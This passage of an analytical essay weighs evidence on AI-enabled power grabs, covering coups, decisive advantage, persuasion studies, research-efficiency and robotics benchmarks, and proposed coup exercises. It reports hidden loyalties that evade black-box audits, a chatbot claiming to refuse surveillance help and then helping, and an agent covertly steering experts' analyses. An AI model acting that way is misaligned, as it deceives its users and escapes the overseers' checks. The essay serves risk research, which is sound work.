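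Nuclear deterrence does not protect a country against a coup at home. A president who takes over the government of a nuclear power also takes over its weapons, and would have a better defence against foreign intervention than the plotters in Gabon had.

### Sabotage by rivals

Rivals might also attack before anyone gained a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts from the idea that states try to preserve their relative power because they can't count on anyone else to protect them. In Pimpale's summary, the three accept that AI could in theory give a decisive advantage, but expect countries that believe this to stop the leader with cyberattacks or even physical attacks. Data centres are large and currently easy to attack, so the threat is credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that a country afraid of losing its sovereignty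 might even risk nuclear war.

Game theory gives some support to this prediction. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* first models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma played once. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. If both do, each gets 2. Sabotage has a higher payoff whatever the other country does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), so both choose it and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Real governments meet repeatedly and can punish sabotage later, which may make cooperation easier. The paper's later models include repeated play, powerful new weapons, and pre-emptive strikes.

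Sabotage by rivals would make a decisive advantage less likely, but they have to notice the danger in time and agree that it is real. If progress comes mostly from software inside one company, rivals may not see how far ahead that company is. Weisiger expects governments that share his doubts to have little reason to attack first. Such a government could be too sceptical to stop a rival that really was about to gain a decisive advantage.

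A mistaken belief that AI could give a decisive advantage could also do harm. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race based on expectations of an overwhelming and lasting advantage would pose serious national security risks. A government could respond to such a race by merging its country's AI projects and keeping their work secret, as in the Apex story. A few officials or executives would then control the best AI in the country. That might make it much easier for them to seize their own state, even if it brought them no closer to ruling the world.

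### What the testability objection reaches

The objection's first premise, that seizing power needs a decisive advantage, is true of attempts to dominate the world through overwhelming cognitive advantage or by outgrowing the global economy. If it is doubtful that AI could give anyone such an advantage, it is also doubtful that those attempts would succeed. The premise is false of a president who gains control of automated forces or gradually removes the checks on presidential power, because the president needs an advantage only over people and institutions at home. Hidden loyalties, hacking and a privately built force are intermediate cases. They may require a large lead, but only over one country's inspectors or armed forces.

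Somebody who accepts this could repair the objection by replacing "a decisive strategic advantage" with "capabilities that nobody has yet observed". No army has robots that can fully replace its soldiers, and Forethought says all its main risk factors depend on much more advanced AI. The new premise is true of most routes to seizing power, but it weakens the objection. Robot soldiers and automated officials are much closer to existing technology than a weapon that could disarm every nuclear power. Armies and governments would also have to introduce them gradually and partly in public, whereas a company could gain a large lead in research without outsiders noticing.

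A supporter of the objection could instead say that seizing one state isn't power concentration in the full sense, which requires lasting power over everyone else. Forethought partly agrees, noting that other countries could prevent lock-in if coup leaders controlled only one state. But if the leaders of several major powers each used AI to end opposition at home, a few people could rule most of humanity even while their countries remained evenly matched. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that AI would let states make permanently binding commitments, which could include promises to leave one another's regimes alone.

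How much the objection matters then depends on which outcome someone is trying to prevent. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that someone gains a decisive advantage and a 30 percent chance that whoever has it uses it to rule the world, which makes the chance of world rule 1.5 percent. Suppose there is also a 5 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup in a major country by a route that needs no such advantage. Proof that a decisive advantage was impossible would remove the first danger but leave the second unchanged. If world rule would do ten times as much harm as the coup, however, the first danger accounts for three quarters of the expected harm (0.15 of 0.20, counting the coup's harm as 1). Someone who works on power concentration mainly to prevent permanent world rule therefore can't answer the objection just by showing that a coup can succeed without a decisive advantage, as one did when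 ten soldiers took over Ghana.

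## Which parts of the power-concentration case can be tested now

Researchers cannot run a trial of a coup, but they can separately study the abilities and conditions that each route to power depends on. Abilities are things an AI system must be able to do, such as persuade people or break into a network. Conditions are facts about the world, such as how far one developer is ahead of its rivals or how much an army relies on machines. Trials and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) can measure abilities, but studying conditions usually requires looking at records or inspecting systems.

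### Persuading the public

80,000 Hours said it would worry less if AI turned out not to be much more persuasive than people. AI is now more persuasive than people in text conversations, even when those people are experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with an AI model or a human persuader. The persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and earned more if they changed more minds. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It also had more than three times the canvassers' effect on real donations to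 a charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on both actions and opinions.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Plotters would probably approach a general by phone or in a private meeting, so the result is little evidence of how persuasive AI would be there. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

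People in these experiments had agreed to the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to what the owner of a popular chatbot could do in secret. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The covert chatbot probably had so little effect because it could argue only when people raised the subject.

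A 1-point shift could matter in a close vote, but the experiment's chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, whereas a company pushing one side could win over only people who disagreed with it. If 40 percent of voters used the company's chatbot and half of them disagreed with the company, a 1-point shift among those who disagreed would change the minds of 0.2 percent of the electorate. They would be changing their minds about one policy, not about how to vote.

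Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects outside experiments and found hardly any. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 American midterms. Republicans spent about 90 percent of this, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This comparison is weak, since many other things move voters and an advertisement isn't a conversation. A better clue is that when one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7 percent replied. At that rate, a campaign that texted a million people would get 17,000 replies, and if one in ten of those who replied changed their vote, it would gain 1,700 votes.

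Fairly simple defences also work. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a card that told people beforehand which view the chatbot would promote and what instructions it had. The card reduced persuasion by at least 2 points on each of the study's 60 issues. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a short general warning helps. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) showed that AI could make people believe conspiracy theories, but that later corrections reversed the effect. All these defences require someone free to warn people or correct the record. A group that already controlled the main chatbots and news outlets could remove these defences, so the results are more reassuring about attempts to gain power than about attempts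 to keep it.

### Steering experts and officials

In the Apex story, the company's AI systems advise the people in charge, so its executives don't need to persuade the public. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a trial that comes closer to this. Fifty specialists in working out cause and effect from data used an AI agent to analyse a policy and recommend whether to continue it. Without the specialists' knowledge, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour at each of four points in the analysis, and again for the final recommendation.

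Participants chose the agent's option in 86 percent of the analytical decisions, when chance alone would give 50 percent. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any explanation of their choices. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant with so few participants. But its preferences on the four earlier decisions predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. If this exploratory result holds up, an adviser could influence a conclusion through technical choices that few people watch, without openly arguing for it.

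Both options were always defensible, so a specialist lost nothing by following the agent. The trial doesn't show that officials would follow an AI adviser's recommendation if doing so were illegal or meant losing their own power.

### AI research and the lead over rivals

An intelligence explosion requires AI that is good at AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of this skill, the ability to choose experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. On eight AI research tasks, a model or a human expert proposed experiments, and the same coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt on each task (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

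The models' final scores show no such acceleration. They have doubled relative to the experts' scores about every 14.6 months since 2023. This matters for power concentration because a developer may gain a more lasting lead from results its rivals can't reach than from reaching the same results sooner, which gains it only time.

The tasks were also easier to score than most real research, and each needed only one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. None of the 540 model solutions they classified contained a newly invented component, but none of the human experts' solutions did either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

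When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the estimated chance that better research judgement alone could keep progress accelerating rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that eight small tasks are a good guide to research at the largest companies. Still, it shows how a measurement on current models can change an estimate about something nobody has observed.

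Faster research gives nobody an advantage if everybody can use the same AI, and Opus 5.5 is on general sale, so the gaps between developers matter at least as much as faster research. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 71.0 out of 100 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 57.5. The order may be different in persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven models from four developers all beat ordinary campaign advertisements, and that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Different companies lead at different things, which is mildly reassuring.

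But we can't tell from public scores how good a company's private models are. Developers have kept some models, such as Claude Mythos, from the general public, and they use new models themselves before releasing them. If research efficiency doubles every three months, a company whose private model is six months ahead of everyone else's is four times as efficient as they are at choosing experiments. At the older rate of doubling every 14 months, the same lead would make it only about 1.35 times as efficient. So a lead of the same number of months gives a larger advantage as progress speeds up.

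Concentration in hardware is easier to measure. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia made 83 percent of AI chip sales by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing power. This is firm evidence of concentration, but several competing companies are far from one group ruling alone. Chips may also matter more as AI makes research labour cheaper. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, an average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

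### Robots and physical force

Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model got five practice attempts at a task and then ten scored ones in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

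This is very far from replacing soldiers. The robot was simulated, nobody tried to stop it, and it acted alone, without weapons or orders. Anthropic has found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, and do better when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. A robot army would therefore need specialised control software as well as a capable general-purpose model.

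The test might also understate the risk, since a group could use drones or armed vehicles that don't need hands. The most important factors for a coup are how much of a country's military force runs without human soldiers and who can command it. Household benchmarks can't measure these, but a defence ministry could, by counting its automated weapons and the people who must consent to their use.

### Whether models will help

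Somebody who doesn't own an AI company has to use models that may refuse their requests. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models requests for help with gaining power, taking it from somebody else, or doing both at once, which it calls power grabbing. The models refused 3.1 percent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense and 23.6 percent of requests for power grabs. They refused 41.3 percent of requests for power grabs at the expense of a whole society.

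These tests did not measure whether models would help with a coup. Each request was a single message that mentioned no illegal means, so helping was often reasonable. The models also answered without the extra reasoning step that many people now use, and an early analysis of eight models suggests that reasoning makes them refuse less. The models' average refusal rates for requests involving power ranged from about 1 percent to 35 percent. This spread matters more than the overall average, because a plotter needs only one capable model that will help.

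Other tests come closer to what an authoritarian government would want from AI. *AuAu* (2026) gave 17 models standing instructions from an authoritarian operator, and only two resisted. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) used more than 2,100 real examples of authoritarian states' attempts to influence opinion abroad, and concluded that current models could help such campaigns substantially. The exploratory study *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) found that a chatbot sometimes said it would not help with surveillance of dissidents and then helped anyway. An automated test that checks only for a refusal would count such an answer as safe.

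A model's refusals offer little protection against whoever controls it, since they can retrain it. They could also give it a hidden loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that audits without access to the model's internals can miss such a loyalty.

| Component | Test | Result | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading the public | Conversations with volunteers (Hackenburg and colleagues), eight weeks of covert argument (Velez and colleagues) | AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, but covert argument moved opinion only 1 point | Years of pressure from someone who controls rival sources of information |
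| Steering experts | Agents with randomly assigned preferences (Herdağdelen and colleagues) | Experts followed the agent in 86 percent of analytical decisions | Officials whose own power is at stake |
| AI research | Choosing experiments on eight tasks (Jaffe and Sherburn) | Best model 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts | Research on the largest models, and choosing which problems to work on |
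| Lead over rivals | The same robot tasks for different developers' models (Artificial Analysis) | 71.0 for the leader, 57.5 for the nearest rival company's model | Private models, and how long a lead lasts |
| Physical force | Simulated household and light industrial work (Artificial Analysis) | 61 successes in 100 attempts | Any military task or human opponent |
| Hacking | A hardened simulated network (AISI) | Two models broke in on every completed run | Alert defenders and military systems |
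| Willingness to help | Requests to take power from others (Martorell and colleagues) | Models refused 23.6 percent | Openly illegal plans, persistent users and owners who retrain the model |
| Hidden loyalty | Audits from outside | Audits can miss it | Systems that an army or government relies on |

### Evidence that counts for both risks

Hacking ability adds to the risk of both misuse and power grabs. A criminal could use it to shut down a hospital, and someone plotting a coup could use it to disable the forces that would defend a government. AISI's hacking tests are usually treated as evidence about misuse, but if a model breaks into a hardened network, estimates of both risks should rise.

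People who raise the testability objection count such results only as evidence about misuse, which makes the difference between the two bodies of evidence look larger than it is.

Evidence that bears on both dangers may not change how anyone should divide effort between them. Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophe from misuse at 4 percent and of a seizure of power at 2 percent, and a new hacking result raises both by half, to 6 and 3 percent. Both dangers now deserve more work, but a catastrophe from misuse is still twice as likely as a seizure of power.

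The ratio changes when a result bears more on one danger than the other, which often depends on who has the ability. Misuse is the main worry if anyone can download a model that breaks into hospitals, but power concentration becomes more of a worry if one company has a model that can break into military networks and keeps it private. Reports of hacking tests would be more useful for comparing the risks if they always included how many groups had access to the model and how soon others were likely to match it.

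### Putting the parts together

None of these tests shows that someone could combine these abilities to overcome institutions that resist. The persuasion results are a reason not to assume it. AI beats champion debaters when people sit down to talk to it, but most voters who got a chatbot's text message ignored it. Courts, officers and journalists could go further and actively oppose a plot, including by using AI themselves, but most of the tests measure only what an attacker can do.

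A plotter doesn't have to defeat every institution. Many past coups succeeded because soldiers who might have resisted stood aside. An exercise in which every officer and judge resisted would make seizing power look harder than it is.

The biological evidence has a similar gap, since the Boston trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Estimating the chance of a pandemic from its results takes a lot of guesswork, as does estimating the chance of a coup from persuasion and hacking scores.

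The gaps in the biological evidence are easier to fill than those in the evidence on power grabs. Researchers could test more of the missing laboratory steps with harmless organisms and expect the results to carry over reasonably well. They can also learn how diseases spread from natural outbreaks. A test of a power grab against this year's officials and safeguards might be a poor guide to next year's, because people, unlike cells and viruses, notice plans and adapt to them. Researchers can partly make up for this by studying the many past coups, but none of those used AI that could replace soldiers and officials.

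Persistence is the least tested part of the case. Most of the tests concern gaining power, though the work on surveillance and influence campaigns also bears on how a group might use power against people. An eight-week experiment can't show whether a regime would last for generations, and it is hard to think of any experiment that could. People who worry mainly about permanent tyranny still have to rely on arguments about why past tyrannies ended and whether AI would remove those causes.

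### Tests that researchers could run next

Exercises with active defenders would help most with the problem of combination. One team would try to take control of an invented government, on a closed network, while others played its officials, judges, officers and journalists. Researchers could decide at random which plotting teams had AI. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in success from 20 to 50 percent, they would need about 40 exercises with AI and 40 without, which would be expensive. They could learn something from fewer exercises by measuring how long the defenders took to notice the plot.

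The exercises would be even more useful if they also varied the defenders' AI. In some, both sides would have the same model, and in others the defenders' model would be six or twelve months older. If plotters did much better with AI even against equally equipped defenders, there would be more reason to worry about coups that need no technological lead. If they did better only with a twelve-month advantage, the danger would depend mostly on the gap between developers. If AI helped the defenders at least as much as the plotters in every version, concern should fall, though by less if the players had known from the start that somebody was plotting.

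Researchers could run persuasion trials with real officials who consent to a study of AI advice. They could copy the design of Herdağdelen and colleagues and randomly assign which of two reasonable policies each official's assistant favours. Suppose nine officials, as on the council in the Apex story, vote on a question that would otherwise be a toss-up, and all nine assistants favour the same option, as they might if one company supplied them. If each official independently follows the assistant 86 percent of the time, that option wins 99.6 percent of the time. If each follows it only 60 percent of the time, the option still wins 73 percent of the time.

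Concern should rise if officials follow their assistants nearly as often as the specialists did, especially if they still do so after a warning. It should fall if most of the effect disappears when officials have a second assistant from another company, or when they must see the best case for each option. A later trial could include options that weaken a court or an election authority, to test whether officials are more careful when the stakes are political.

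Tests of refusal could also go further than PowerBench by including long conversations, explicitly illegitimate aims and instructions from an operator who claims government authority. If most leading models refused under all these conditions, outsiders and junior insiders would find it harder to use AI in a plot. This result should do little to reduce concern about a company's owners or a government with its own copy of a model.

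Developers could report how far their private models are ahead of public ones without running any experiment. For each new model, a company would record when it first used the model internally, when the public could use it, and how it scored on tests such as TasteVal on both dates. An auditor could then work out how many months ahead the private model was and compare it with rivals' private models. If the lead grew from two months to twelve while AI was also speeding up research, that would be one of the clearest warnings of a coming decisive advantage, while a lead that stayed short for several years would be good evidence against one. But a company planning to use its lead would have a strong reason to understate it, so a low figure should reassure people only if someone outside the company has checked it.
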